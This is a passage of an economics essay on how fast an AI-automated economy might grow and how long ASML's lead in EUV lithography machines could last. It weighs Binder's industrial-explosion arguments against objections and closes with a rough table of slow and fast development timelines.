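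Regulation could slow growth more. Binder replies that an automated economy could be built almost anywhere, so a country that banned it would fall behind others that allowed it. This argument is convincing for steel and robots but much less so for advanced chips, because a few governments control access to the machines needed to make them. Export controls have kept ASML from selling EUV machines to China for years, despite the profits it could make there.

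A lack of demand is unlikely to stop growth in the first decade. Binder estimates that giving everyone in the world the living standards of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output, or between three and four doublings. After that, growth would depend more on what governments and companies wanted, including weapons.

A few tasks might also be hard to automate. Binder argues that if people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before workers ran short, because everyone else could move to that task. This argument works for tasks that people can learn quickly, but displaced office workers would need years to learn to build EUV optics. Moving workers also doesn't fix a shortage of machines.

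Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu tested the weak-link argument and other objections in a 2023 review, *Explosive growth from AI automation*. Shulman, who recommends the review, says it found few plausible numbers for which these arguments would keep growth below 30 percent a year. The review was more cautious and left physical bottlenecks as one of the main open questions. Even if the economy grew by 30 percent a year, the owner of a bottleneck could become rich.

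In *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, Grilo (2026) fairly objects that Binder shows an industrial explosion is possible but says very little about how likely it is. The equation gives the fastest possible growth once robots can do everything. Jones and Tonetti forecast slower growth largely because they doubt that automation will get that far soon.

### How long a lead in chipmaking could last

These growth rates and the earlier estimates of development time together give a rough range for ASML's lead. Suppose that when AI reaches general capability, a rival would still need ten years to match ASML's current EUV machine without AI's help. It would then have to expand production from 5 machines a year to 100, a little over four doublings.

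| | Slow assumptions | Fast assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Developing the machine | 7 years (thinking was 30% of the work) | 2 years (thinking was 60%, and AI halves the trials) |
| Expanding production | 10 years (doubling every 2.4 years) | 5 years (doubling every 1.2 years) |
| Total | 17 years | 7 years |

The fast case requires robots that can do precision assembly within about two years of general capability, which is optimistic. The slow case may be too pessimistic, because a rival could start building factories before its machine was finished. China could also be less than ten years behind by then if its EUV project keeps making progress. Around ten years therefore seems a reasonable central guess for ASML's lead, although a government willing to pay for a few expensive machines could have them much sooner.

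TSMC's lead could be shorter, because Samsung and Intel mainly need better yields and more customers, and AI could help raise yields within a few wafer runs.

ASML's machines could stop being scarce before a rival catches up, because ASML can use robots too. If it started at 110 machines a year and doubled its output every 1.2 years, it would make 16 times as many after about five years. But the shortage would still get worse if demand for chips doubled every year, as the rest of the economy might.

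Fast growth could also widen a lead. As Binder points out, a two-year head start in an economy that doubles every year means four times the production. If ASML and its suppliers automated their factories first, they could make lithography machines plentiful before a rival sold any. ASML would still be ahead but could no longer charge scarcity prices.
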